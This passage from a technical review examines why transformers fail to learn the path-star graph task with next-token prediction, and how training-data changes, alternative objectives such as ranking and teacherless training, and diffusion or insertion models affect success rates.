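Frydenlund suspects that this even division teaches the model to spread its probability over several leading nodes, a habit it needs to lose. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, that the model gains less by not guessing when the split has more ways. At a two-way split, a model that stops guessing lowers its loss from ln 2 to zero, a gain of 0.69. At a three-way split, the best possible loss is ln 2, so the gain over guessing is ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41. At a four-way split, the gain is 0.29.

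In 37 of the 40 runs, though, the models beat chance on path-star graphs by more than 10 percentage points, which no run on the plain task did. The models learned something from the D-ary trees about choosing the leading node, but too slowly or too weakly to reach 95 per cent.

### Where each method stops working

The table gives the percentage of successful runs. A dash means that Frydenlund did not test the combination.

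| Training change | Nodes per arm (M) | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node from anywhere on the arm | 5 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| | 7 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Several nodes from the arm | 5 | 100 | 75 | 40 | 80 |
| | 7 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 9 | 20 | – | – | – |
| Mixed lengths | 2 to 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 2 to 7 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 2 to 9 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
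| | 2 to 12 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Split trees | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 7 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| | 9 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D-ary trees | 5 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | 7 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Each cell has only five runs, so the difference between 20 and 60 per cent is two runs, and the ranking of neighbouring cells means little. The overall decline is still clear. None of these changes made the forward order reliable on graphs with three or more arms of nine nodes, which have at most 41 nodes.

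Some of the failed runs had probably not finished learning. On seven-node arms, all 20 split-tree runs beat chance by more than 10 points, but only 12 reached 95 per cent. The model's depth may also matter. Frydenlund gave it eight layers so that it could follow arms of up to seven nodes one edge at a time. Longer arms may require it to learn the doubling method, and nobody knows whether that is harder.

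Frydenlund also points out that varied targets and mixed lengths use examples inefficiently, because each example contains only one prediction that the cheat can't make. The easy, medium and hard versions of that prediction have to come from different examples. A split tree puts several such predictions in one answer, and the six-node tree above has three (the 8, the 2 and the 12). This may be why split trees kept working on two arms of nine nodes, where most other changes had begun to fail.

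### Why an earlier experiment found no benefit

Hu and colleagues had already tried replacing the target in the query with a node from the middle of the arm, but accuracy stayed poor. They also tried inserting the last few nodes of the correct arm, starting from a random point, before the answer, which should also supply shorter walks, but this did not work either. They suspected that easy shortcuts still left too little useful training signal.

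To explain the conflict, Frydenlund repeated the varied-target experiment on five-node arms in a setting close to the original, with a fixed set of one million examples, 100 possible labels and the query after the graph. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 in the newer setting. One run each succeeded with two, three and four arms, and none succeeded with five.

At a success rate of 3 in 20, five runs have a 44 per cent chance of all failing, so a researcher could easily conclude that the method doesn't work at all. They would need 19 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

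The results of Hu and colleagues hardly conflict with Frydenlund's. Hu and colleagues tested three graph shapes. In the original setting, Frydenlund's models succeeded in one run of five on graphs with two arms of five nodes, and in none on graphs with five arms of five nodes. The third shape had two arms of 20 nodes, far longer than any that Frydenlund's models learned.

Hu and colleagues also drew the replacement target only from the nodes between the start and the end. For a five-node arm, this gives walks of zero, one or two lookups, but the test requires three. Their description doesn't make clear whether the unchanged examples stayed in the training set. If they didn't, the test required a longer walk than any in training. Frydenlund's version also allows the end node as a target.

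The fixed dataset and the spare labels also make it easier for a model to memorise leading nodes, as Frydenlund's 2024 models did. Hu and colleagues trained for 100 passes over 8 million examples, with 50 possible node labels. For two arms of five nodes, 50 labels allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ pairings of a graph with a target, so their training set covered about one pairing in 230 million. In the newer setting, every label appears in every graph, so a model can't recognise a training example by which labels it contains.

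These reasons are plausible, but Frydenlund changed the dataset, the number of labels and the position of the query at once, so the drop from 16 successes to 3 doesn't show how much each change contributed. Frydenlund also suggests that others may have used unsuitable training settings.

Later work has mostly used fixed datasets with one graph size at a time. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares training objectives on 300,000 examples per graph shape, over 100 passes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses 200,000 examples to test how well a method learns from limited data. That is a reasonable use of the task, but a failure of next-token prediction under these conditions doesn't show what it could learn from more varied examples. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* describes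 the failure as persisting "even with sufficient amounts of data", which is right about the amount of data but doesn't address its variety.

### The same pattern on general graphs

Saparov and colleagues found a similar dependence on training data in graphs of many shapes. Their model receives a shuffled edge list, a start node and a goal, and must name only the next node on a path to the goal. Because it doesn't have to predict any later nodes, the Clever Hans cheat can't help it. They measure difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

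They trained three six-layer models without a causal mask on 883 million fresh examples each, with graphs of up to 41 nodes. They trained one model on random graphs, in which the lookahead was usually one or two and large values were exponentially rare. It scored 93 per cent on problems with a lookahead of four and 26 per cent at five. They trained another on star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms. It learned the star graphs perfectly and did well on most other problems, but reached only 65 per cent on the random graphs.

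The remaining model, trained on "balanced" graphs in which every lookahead was equally common, performed almost perfectly on all three kinds. To build such a graph, Saparov and colleagues begin with a chain of L edges from the start to the goal and add other branches at least as long. At this point the start is the only node with no incoming edge, and every other node has exactly one. To remove these giveaways, they add a chain leading into the start and extra nodes with several incoming or outgoing edges.

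The star-graph result supports training on graphs of mixed sizes. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models could not learn the leading node by itself from graphs of one size. In the star-graph result, a model learned it from graphs of many sizes, although it also had the advantage of unmasked attention.

Balanced data did not remove the limit on graph size. In another experiment, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on 236 million balanced examples, with 14 runs for each maximum graph size. The share of runs that learned the task became very small as the graphs grew. Frydenlund puts it at under 20 per cent for graphs of more than 40 nodes. The amount of training matters, since a six-layer model trained on 883 million examples learned graphs of up to 41 nodes.

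Larger models were no more reliable. Saparov and colleagues compared models with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 nodes. The larger models reached a partial solution sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to solve the task. Decoder-only models showed the same pattern. In a separate test, models read each edge as a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and they also had more difficulty as the graphs grew. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

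### Wasted supervision

Nagarajan accepts that mixed lengths should help, writing in the *FAQ* that he would expect a model trained on graphs of varying complexity to solve the problem. He cites the k-hop experiments of Sanford and colleagues, who trained models on a mixture of hops. He thinks a problem that requires several steps needs some form of stepwise supervision, which can come from easier examples or from written-out reasoning.

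He makes a different point about the path-star task, which is that ordinary training can waste supervision already in the data. This happens when the cheat uses up the signal from the later answer nodes. Adding shorter graphs gives the model another way to learn what it missed, but doesn't recover the supervision wasted in the original answer.

In Frydenlund's experiments with varied targets on five-node arms, only one of the five answer tokens in each example still requires a walk back from the target, and learning can take tens of millions of examples. The data changes refute the idea that next-token prediction can't learn the task, but they don't show that it learns efficiently. Nagarajan argues that practitioners should care about efficiency even where a model eventually succeeds.

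### Checks for a dataset designer

These experiments suggest some checks for anyone who trains a model on worked answers. They used small models and artificial graphs, so applying the results to other kinds of data is an inference.

To find which answer tokens the model must learn the skill from, a designer can write down the simplest way to predict each token from the prompt and the correct tokens before it. In the path-star task, this singles out the leading node. Almost all models in the experiments learned the Clever Hans cheat, which supports the claim that models find such simple rules. But a simple rule does not guarantee failure, because varied targets and mixed lengths can still work even though they leave the cheat available. It is unknown whether a designer can find the tokens needed for learning the skill as easily in ordinary text.

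The designer should then measure accuracy on those tokens separately, because in experiments average accuracy hid the failure at the leading node.

If accuracy on a decision token stays at chance, the training set may need easier versions of that decision. The experiments support varying the number of dependent steps in these examples, since varying the number of arms had no effect. They also support including the shortest cases, where the model can almost copy the answer, but not so many that they crowd out the long ones, as happened in Saparov and colleagues' random graphs. Keeping full-length cases in the mixture also seems wise, though no experiment here isolates their effect.

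A method needs several runs with different random seeds before it can be called a failure. On graphs with two arms of seven nodes, split trees worked in three runs and fell short in two, though the runs differed only in their seed. Experiments on path-star graphs and general graphs support this. Fresh examples are also worth using where a program can generate them, but the evidence for their separate effect is weaker because Frydenlund changed the labels and the prompt layout at the same time.

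## Which training objectives make the forward order learnable?

Varied targets, mixed lengths and trees all work by adding easier examples. A different training objective can create easier problems from the existing examples. In the answer "4 8 2 7", for example, a model trained with teacher forcing predicts the 2 by looking up the node after the 8. If the 8 is missing from the input, or if the model must predict the 2 before it reads the 8, the shortest way to find the 2 is to look up the node one step inward from the target, 7. That lookup is also the first step of the walk back to the leading node.

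### Hiding the whole answer

Teacherless training replaces every revealed answer token with the same dummy token. Monea, Joulin and Grave (2023) had designed it in *PaSS* to make text generation faster, and Bachmann and Nagarajan used it to block the Clever Hans cheat. With □ for the dummy token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacherless}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, \underbrace{\square, \dots, \square}_{i-1}).$$

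The dummy tokens indicate only which position in the answer the model is filling. The model also receives them at test time, so it fills each position without seeing what it wrote in the others.

Suppose a model guesses evenly among the three arms of the running example. Its loss is 1.10 on the 8 and 1.10 on the 2. If it then learns to find the node one step inward from the 7, the loss on the 2 disappears, even though the model is still guessing the 8. Under teacher forcing, the cheat would already have removed the loss on the 2.

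The table gives the percentage of test answers with every node correct, after training on 200,000 examples per graph shape.

| Arms (D) | Nodes per arm (M) | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-2 Large learned four of the six shapes, including one with ten arms, and GPT-Mini learned only the smallest. GPT-2 Large is both pretrained and three times as deep, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

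The zeros are a different kind of failure from the guessing under ordinary training. In most of the teacherless failures, according to Bachmann and Nagarajan, the model could not fit even the training data. It had no cheat to use and never learned to fill in an arm. Every teacherless model that fit the training data also solved new graphs.

During training on five arms of five nodes, GPT-2 Large became accurate on the later nodes first and on the leading node last, without being instructed to work from right to left. Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected this order. The node just before the target is the easiest to find from the prompt alone, and once the model can find it, the node before that takes only one more lookup. The model's input never contains the nodes it has found, so it must hold the result of each lookup internally and work out the whole arm before it can write the leading node.

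The usual theory of step-by-step supervision doesn't easily account for this success, because it covers intermediate steps placed before the final answer, as in a scratchpad. Here the steps come after the leading node, and the model is trained to predict them without receiving them as input. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that existing results don't fully explain why such steps help.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also take the result as confirmation that the cheat caused the original failure. Frydenlund objects that hiding the answer both blocks the cheat and supplies shorter versions of the problem. Frydenlund is right, but the two accounts overlap, since Bachmann and Nagarajan themselves say that blocking the cheat helps because the model then learns shorter walks from the later nodes.

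### Hiding or replacing part of the answer

Full hiding may be more than the task needs. In the 2025 experiments, Frydenlund hid only some of the revealed nodes, chosen afresh for each example. The model still generates its answer in the normal way at test time, one token after another, and the loss is still the next-token loss:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, \tilde r_1, \dots, \tilde r_{i-1}),$$

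where r̃ is the answer with some nodes masked or replaced. Developers have long used this kind of noise to keep ordinary language models from overfitting, which matters to Frydenlund's argument that standard methods are enough.

If the 8 is masked, the model has to find the 2 from the target, but if the 8 is visible, it can cheat by using that instead. Longer arms add a third possibility. Suppose that in the arm s → a → b → c → t, a is visible, b is masked, and the model must predict c. It can look inward once from t or outward twice from a. Outward lookups never lead to the right leading node, and Frydenlund says it is unclear whether training on them helps the model learn the inward walk.

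There were four versions:

- **Random masking** hides nodes independently of their place in the answer.
- **Span masking** hides runs of neighbouring nodes and leaves mostly single nodes visible between them, so that the model rarely sees two correct nodes in a row.
- **Span replacement** puts random nodes from the graph in those places.
- **The mixed version** uses both masks and random nodes.

A random node removes information and also makes the cheat produce a wrong answer, so the model learns to rely on the cheat less. For example, if the input has 5 where the 8 should be, following the edge from 5 gives 10, while the target is still 2. Random nodes also make training noisier. Frydenlund also found that when hiding spans, it is important not to hide the leading node every time, possibly because the model has to continue from a visible leading node at test time.

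Frydenlund borrowed the replacement idea from scheduled sampling, in which the model trains partly on its own outputs. Bachmann and Nagarajan had dismissed such methods, arguing that they address accumulating errors, not a model's failure to learn a good next-token predictor in the first place. Span replacement nevertheless succeeded in 13 of 20 runs on two- and three-arm graphs with five or seven nodes per arm. Random nodes differ somewhat from a model's own outputs, but with three or more arms, a model that guesses the leading node would also receive wrong nodes as input most of the time. The dismissal therefore seems premature, at least for small graphs.

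All versions became unreliable as the graphs grew. On arms of nine nodes, random masking and span masking each succeeded in only 2 of 20 runs.

### Predicting the next few tokens

Multi-token prediction leaves the input alone and changes the targets. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, which comes from *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), a single transformer body feeds k output layers, called heads. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on:

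$$\mathcal{L}_{k\text{-token}} = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

Here T is the length of the sequence and qₘ is the probability that head m assigns to a token. With k = 1 this is ordinary next-token prediction. During training the model still receives the correct earlier tokens as input. At test time it generates with just the first head, so the other heads affect the output only through their role in training the shared body.

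The first head can still use the cheat of looking up the next edge from the last node in the input. But when the input ends in "4", the second head must predict the 2 before the 8 has appeared, and that lookup doesn't help.

Huang and colleagues trained a 16-million-parameter model on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With 500,000 training examples, accuracy averaged over three runs was 100 per cent for multi-token prediction with k = 2, which predicts only one extra token, and 50 per cent for next-token prediction. They also found that multi-token prediction beats next-token prediction on graphs that don't allow the cheat, so its advantage can't come only from avoiding the cheat.

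Predicting one extra token is enough on a five-node arm because the second head supplies the two shorter walks that the first head needs. Call the nodes s, a, b, c and t again. After s and a, the second head has to predict c, which is one inward lookup from the target, t. After s alone, it has to predict b, which is two lookups away. The first head's hard prediction is a, which is three lookups away.

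On an arm of 20 nodes, the same objective looks much less helpful. After the start node, the second head's target is 17 inward lookups away. Most of its later targets are two outward lookups from the last revealed node, so the model could fit them with a slightly longer cheat. The five-node results can't confirm this reasoning, but if it is right, the number of predicted tokens has to grow with the length of the arm.

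### Predicting all the remaining nodes

A more thorough objective trains the model to predict the whole rest of the arm at every position. Frydenlund added such a loss to the ordinary next-token loss and tried three forms of it.

The simplest objective is the bag of words, which ignores order. After "4", the training target gives 8, 2 and 7 a probability of one third each. To do well, the model has to identify the nodes in the correct arm. The first it can find is 2, which is one lookup from the target node.

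The second form gives nearer nodes more weight, for instance 1/2 for the 8, 1/3 for the 2 and 1/6 for the 7. On long arms, this leaves little weight for the node just before the target, from which the model could most easily learn its first inward lookup. If the weights fall in equal steps over eight remaining nodes, that node gets under 6 per cent of the weight, compared with 12.5 per cent in a bag of words. Frydenlund also attributes this method's poor results to the tiny weights given to distant nodes.

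The third form, ranking into the future, drops the weights and asks only for an order. After "4", the 8 should score higher than the 2, the 2 higher than the 7, and all three higher than any node outside the arm. If σᵢ[j] is the score that the model gives to answer node j when it is about to write node i, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=i}^{M}\sum_{k=j+1}^{M}\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (\sigma_i[j] - \sigma_i[k])\bigr),$$

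plus a matching term for the nodes outside the arm. Each pair costs nothing once the node that should come first leads by at least 1. In the running example, the position after "4" has 3 pairs within the arm and 18 pairs that set an arm node against one of the six others. Frydenlund found the second kind crucial in early trials. A model that has learned only the cheat scores all three leading nodes equally, and these pairs penalise exactly that.

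The table shows how many runs succeeded for each of Frydenlund's methods, with the same set-up and 95 per cent threshold as in the training-data experiments. Each cell covers two to five arms, with five runs for each number of arms, unless it shows a smaller total.

| Objective | M = 5 | M = 7 | M = 9 | M = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | – |
| Span masking | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
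| Span replacement | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Span masking and replacement | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Bag of words | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decreasing weights | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | – |
| Ranking | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Ranking is the most reliable objective on long arms. It worked in 13 of 20 runs on 12-node arms, where split trees never did, and in 3 of 5 runs on two arms of 15 nodes. Even the unsuccessful ranking runs on arms of nine or more nodes all beat chance by at least 10 percentage points, so some might have succeeded with longer training.

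The ranking models that succeeded on those long arms had only nine layers. Walking from the target to the leading node takes ten lookups on a 12-node arm and 13 on a 15-node arm, too many for nine layers to do one after another. The successful models must therefore combine lookups in parallel.

The number of arms mattered more than their length for the bag-of-words objective. When arms had up to nine nodes, it succeeded in 28 of 30 runs with two or three arms but in only 3 of 30 with four or five. Frydenlund doesn't explain the gap.

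*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* independently proposes a ranking loss, which trains a model to order upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. It too reports success on star graphs where next-token prediction fails.

### Models with extra components

Several groups built new kinds of model in response to this failure. Each design makes the model's internal state at some point carry information about the rest of the answer.

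*Semformer* adds planning tokens between the prompt and the answer. A separate autoencoder compresses the coming answer into a few vectors, and the language model learns to reproduce those vectors at its planning tokens from the prompt alone. The models were pretrained versions of GPT-2. According to Frydenlund, a simple baseline in *Semformer*, a bag of words over the answer, performed nearly as well as the full method and solved most of the graphs. Most of the gain on this task therefore seems to come from having to predict the future nodes rather than from the autoencoder.

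The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues has two encoders. One reads the beginning of a sequence from left to right, and the other reads the end from right to left. The model uses both to predict the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. If the beginning stops at "4" and the end is "7", the token before the end is 2, which takes one inward lookup to find. If the end is "2 7", the token before it is 8. Training thus includes predicting the path in reverse order, although the model still writes its answer forwards. Hu and colleagues report that the model learned star graphs on which forward-only training stayed at chance.

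Running a second encoder takes a lot of compute, and Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) tried to get the same benefit with smaller changes in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*. Their model predicts several tokens ahead jointly, so the prediction for a later token can use the true tokens in between. To keep the model from relying on those tokens alone, a bottleneck forces the extra predictions to draw on the hidden state at the current position, so that state has to contain the information about later nodes.

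*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes an objective that trains the model to predict its next latent, or internal state, from its current latent and the next token. The state after "4", combined with an 8, has to predict the state after "4 8", so it must already contain what the model will need to continue down the arm. A state that stored the next nodes on every arm would also meet this requirement, so the objective encourages the model to choose one arm in advance but doesn't force it to.

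With 200,000 examples, next-latent prediction came close to 100 per cent accuracy on all three graph shapes in that paper, while the Belief State Transformer failed on the largest. The comparison is about learning from little data, so it doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues, who trained on 8 million examples.

### Why reports on multi-token prediction disagree

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* reports that multi-token prediction fails on star graphs, whereas Huang and colleagues report 100 per cent accuracy with it. Teacherless training, which Bachmann and Nagarajan also describe as predicting multiple tokens, succeeds with some models and fails with others. The next table compares the main objectives on two small graph shapes. It gives accuracy where the source reports it, and otherwise the number of successful runs.

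| Objective | Training examples | Pretrained | D = 2, M = 5 | D = 5, M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacherless, GPT-2 Large | 200,000 | Yes | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Teacherless, GPT-Mini | 200,000 | No | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Teacherless, Mamba | 200,000 | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Two tokens ahead, 16 million parameters | 500,000 | No | 100% | – |
| Random masking | Up to 100 million | No | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
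| Span masking | Up to 100 million | No | 5 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs |
| Bag of words | Up to 100 million | No | 5 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |
| Decreasing weights | Up to 100 million | No | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| Ranking | Up to 100 million | No | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |

Part of the disagreement arises because "multi-token prediction" can mean two things: filling in the whole answer with none of its nodes revealed, or predicting one extra token with all earlier nodes revealed. The first gives the model plenty of short walks but removes every easy prediction, so weaker models can't begin to fit it. The second keeps the easy predictions but may supply too few short walks on long arms.

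The amount of data also matters. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, multi-token prediction pulled ahead of next-token prediction as the training set grew, so an objective can seem useless with a small training set but reach a perfect score with a larger one. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* used 300,000 examples per graph shape, fewer than the 500,000 used to reach the perfect score. Its graphs and models also differ, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference in results.

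Results also vary between runs. Random masking failed in two of five runs on the smallest graph in the table and in only one of five on the larger one, a difference that is almost certainly due to chance. An experiment with one run per setting could therefore show either success or failure.

These differences make it unsafe to judge across papers which objective works best. The ranking objective did best in Frydenlund's experiments, which compare objectives fairly except that the models with a loss over future nodes had one extra layer. Frydenlund didn't test the parallel heads of Huang and colleagues, and nobody has run all of these objectives on the same graphs with the same amount of data.

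### Is the task a good test of new architectures?

Frydenlund argues that the standard path-star task is not a good test of planning, and names Semformer and the Belief State Transformer as examples of its misuse. Next-token prediction fails on the standard version but succeeds after small changes to the training data. A new architecture that outperforms next-token prediction on the standard version may therefore have overcome a quirk of the task without being any better at planning.

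The usual set-up also biases the comparison, because it encourages memorisation and because researchers can tune a new method that beats chance but not a baseline stuck at chance. Frydenlund applies the same standard to the ranking loss and does not claim that it improves planning in general. It may even be unsuitable for ordinary text, where the next token depends on grammar and meaning, and ranking by nearness means something quite different. Frydenlund therefore attached the extra losses to an inner layer, so that they would interfere less with the model's next-token predictions.

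The objection is convincing against papers that base a claim about planning on this task alone. Frydenlund acknowledges that *Semformer* and the paper by Hu and colleagues both include other experiments. The task is also still a fair test of something narrower, how much a method can learn from the same answers. Ordinary training gets one useful prediction from each path-star answer, however long the arm is. Ranking and teacherless training get several, and on a fixed set of 200,000 examples that difference determined whether GPT-2 Large guessed or solved the graph.

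## Can a model find the easy order by itself?

A model that can fill in the answer in any order sometimes learns to start at the target and work inward. Some recent diffusion models do this without training on reversed answers. Frydenlund's 2024 models could also fill in the answer in any order and solved some path-star graphs, but they did not adopt that order.

### Filling in blanks

A masked diffusion model learns by filling in blanks. For each training example, the training procedure picks a masking rate τ between 0 and 1, then hides each answer node with probability τ. The model has no causal mask, so it can use the prompt and all the visible answer nodes to predict the hidden ones. If r̃ is the partly hidden answer and □ marks a blank, the loss is

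$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tilde r}\Bigl[\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i:\,\tilde r_i=\square}\log p_\theta(r_i\mid x,\tilde r)\Bigr],$$

where 𝔼 is the average over masking rates and hidden patterns.

Generation starts with every answer position blank. At each step the model predicts a node for every blank, and a separate rule, which *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* (2025) calls a planner, selects which prediction to keep. The rule can pick a position at random, which is the true reverse of the hiding process according to *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), or it can keep the model's most confident prediction.

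The iterative masked models that Frydenlund trained, including the encoder-only model, learn in nearly the same way.

### What each hidden pattern teaches

In the running example, the answer is "4 8 2 7". The query names the 4 and the 7, so it hardly matters whether those two are hidden. That leaves three patterns from which the model can learn something:

| Answer with blanks | Finding the 8 | Finding the 2 |
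|---|---|---|
| 4 □ 2 7 | Look inward once, from 2 | Already visible |
| 4 8 □ 7 | Already visible | Look outward from 8, or inward from 7 |
| 4 □ □ 7 | Look inward twice, from 7 | Look inward once, from 7 |

Only the second pattern allows the Clever Hans cheat, and only the 8 in the third pattern needs a chain of lookups. On longer arms, several hidden nodes in a row can require longer chains.

The factor 1/τ makes this training equivalent to filling in the answer in every possible order and averaging the losses. The 2 comes before the 8 in half of those orders, so half the training weight on the 8 falls on cases that need a single lookup.

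Suppose a model has learned to copy from the query and to make single lookups, but nothing more. It still guesses among three leading nodes when the 2 is hidden, which leaves a training loss of 1.10 × ½ = 0.55. Its accuracy in use depends on the rule for filling blanks:

- From left to right, it has to guess the 8 and is right one time in three.
- In random order, it fills in the 2 first half the time, so it is right in two cases out of three.
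- With the most confident proposal first, it fills in the 2 before the 8 and is always right.

The model can also lower the remaining loss of 0.55 by learning the double lookup. It can then fill in the blanks in any order, or all at once. The same training can therefore lead to two different solutions.

### Frydenlund's models solved the arm all at once

Frydenlund tested the iterative models by having them fill in the answer either in a single step or in M steps, where each step could use the nodes filled in earlier. The results were the same.

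The successful models must therefore have traced the path from the target to the leading node internally, as in teacherless training. This fits Frydenlund's finding that training with no revealed nodes worked about as well.

The failed runs are more surprising. A model that could make one inward lookup, but not a chain of them, should have failed when filling in the answer in one step and succeeded when using several. Frydenlund expected the models to be able to write the target in the last position and then work back from it, which should be much easier than finding the leading node directly, but reports that this did not happen. Either the failed models had not learned the inward lookup, or they filled in the positions in an order that made no use of it.

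Frydenlund suspects that the models failed to find the easy order because their training treats all orders alike, but says the difficulty of this particular task may also be to blame. Missing the easy order matters for longer arms, where an internal walk runs into the depth limit.

### Diffusion models that start at the target

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* found the order that Frydenlund had looked for. The asymmetry is that the path branches going out from the start but not going back from the target. The paper compares a masked diffusion model with a left-to-right model built on the same 12-layer transformer. Each setting had ten runs, each trained on up to 50 million fresh graphs. A run counted as converged when whole-answer accuracy stayed above 95 per cent for ten checks in a row.

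The diffusion model needed far fewer examples than the left-to-right model, and its advantage grew with the size of the graph. In one comparison, on graphs with two arms of ten nodes, the left-to-right model had not converged when training ended. The pattern held for larger and smaller models, although both kinds learned sooner with more parameters.

The left-to-right model learned many of the smaller graphs with shuffled edges, forward answers and teacher forcing, apparently because the loss in these experiments covers the prompt as well as the answer. With the loss restricted to the answer, the model failed when trained on the same number of examples. The labels are random, but a node in the middle of an arm occurs in two edges, so its second appearance is partly predictable. Learning to predict it may teach the model something about how edges connect, though the paper does not settle the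 mechanism. Since the left-to-right model can learn the task, the paper's comparison is about how much data each model needs.

The paper recorded the order in which the diffusion model filled in positions on 20,000 test graphs, with the model keeping one node per step. On several graph shapes, the model worked from the target back to the start.

This order also removes the need for depth. The diffusion model got 99.96 per cent of the nodes right on two arms of 20 nodes, which are too long for 12 layers to follow one lookup at a time. It could do this because each step required only one more lookup.

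Filling in several nodes per step made it much worse:

| Nodes filled in per step | Average accuracy per node (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96 |
| 2 | 99.57 |
| 4 | 75.55 |
| 8 | 35.55 |

With eight nodes per step, accuracy in the middle of the arm fell to about 4 per cent. This is the opposite of Frydenlund's result, in which one step was as good as many. The diffusion model could carry out short chains of lookups but not long ones.

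The paper then gave both models the same problem. They needed similar amounts of data when they wrote the path in reverse, when they predicted only the leading node, and when they received the leading node in advance. The test with only the leading node is the most informative because it removes the other answer positions, which the diffusion model could use to work backwards. Without them, the diffusion model lost its advantage, so the paper concludes that the model had found a shortcut around lookahead rather than learned to look ahead.

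### Some runs miss the easy order

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, used five arms of five nodes, with 800,000 training examples and eight runs per method. The left-to-right model stayed at about 20 per cent, which is chance. They report nearly perfect accuracy for standard masked diffusion and for two variants that divide the answer into blocks:

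- **Block diffusion** completes the blocks from left to right but can fill in the nodes within a block in any order.
- **Scatter** works on all blocks at once, but goes from left to right within each.

However, their plot of the eight standard diffusion runs shows some succeeding while others stagnate, so "nearly perfect" fits the successful runs better than the method as a whole.

For the path "67 26 51 9 72", a successful and a failed run of Scatter both first filled in the two ends, 67 and 72. The successful run next wrote the 9 beside the target, then completed the path. The failed run next wrote 82, the wrong leading node, beside the start and ended with "67 82 54 5 72".

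Wang and colleagues argue that only the reverse order gives a robust learning signal, so training becomes a search for that signal, which fails in some runs. They tested this by hiding nodes near the start more often, which leaves the target side visible and gives the model more practice at inward lookups. The model learned faster at first, which fits their argument. But ordinary random hiding caught up by 200,000 training steps and reached a higher final accuracy. So the extra practice didn't make the result more reliable, and the other hiding patterns seem to provide a useful signal too.

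A third blockwise model, Jigsaw, gives clearer evidence that order matters. It picks the block it predicts with the most confidence, then writes that block from left to right. With blocks of four nodes it got almost no paths right, because it had to write the first node of a block before the nodes that would have identified it. Blocks of two were partly successful, and accuracy was close to 100 per cent with blocks of one, which let the model choose which position to fill at every step.

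### When the model doesn't know where the target goes

All these graphs have arms of equal length, so the model can immediately write the target in the last position. *Insertion Language Models* (Patel, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) introduces harder datasets in which arm lengths vary and the start node need not be the centre. Its model starts with an empty answer rather than blanks and inserts one node at a time into any gap, so in the running example it could go from "4 7" to "4 2 7" and then to "4 8 2 7".

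*A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Insertion Language Models* (2026) gives the percentage of entirely correct answers on the three sets:

| Model | Easy: 3 equal arms, paths of 5 | Medium: 2 arms, paths of up to 6 | Hard: 5 arms, paths of up to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 32.3 | 75.0 | 23.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 100 | 36.5 | 21.0 |
| Insertion | 100 | 100 | 99.1 |

Masked diffusion goes from perfect on the easy set to worse than the left-to-right model on the harder ones. A likely reason is that it must assign each node to a numbered position. If path lengths vary, it can't place the target without computing the path's length, which requires following the path node by node, a long process it could otherwise avoid. The insertion model can put the 2 next to the 7 without computing how many nodes will come before it. The harder sets differ from the easy one in several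 ways, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits Patel and colleagues' complaint that masked diffusion fixes the number of blanks in advance.

### Does the order come from training or from the decoding rule?

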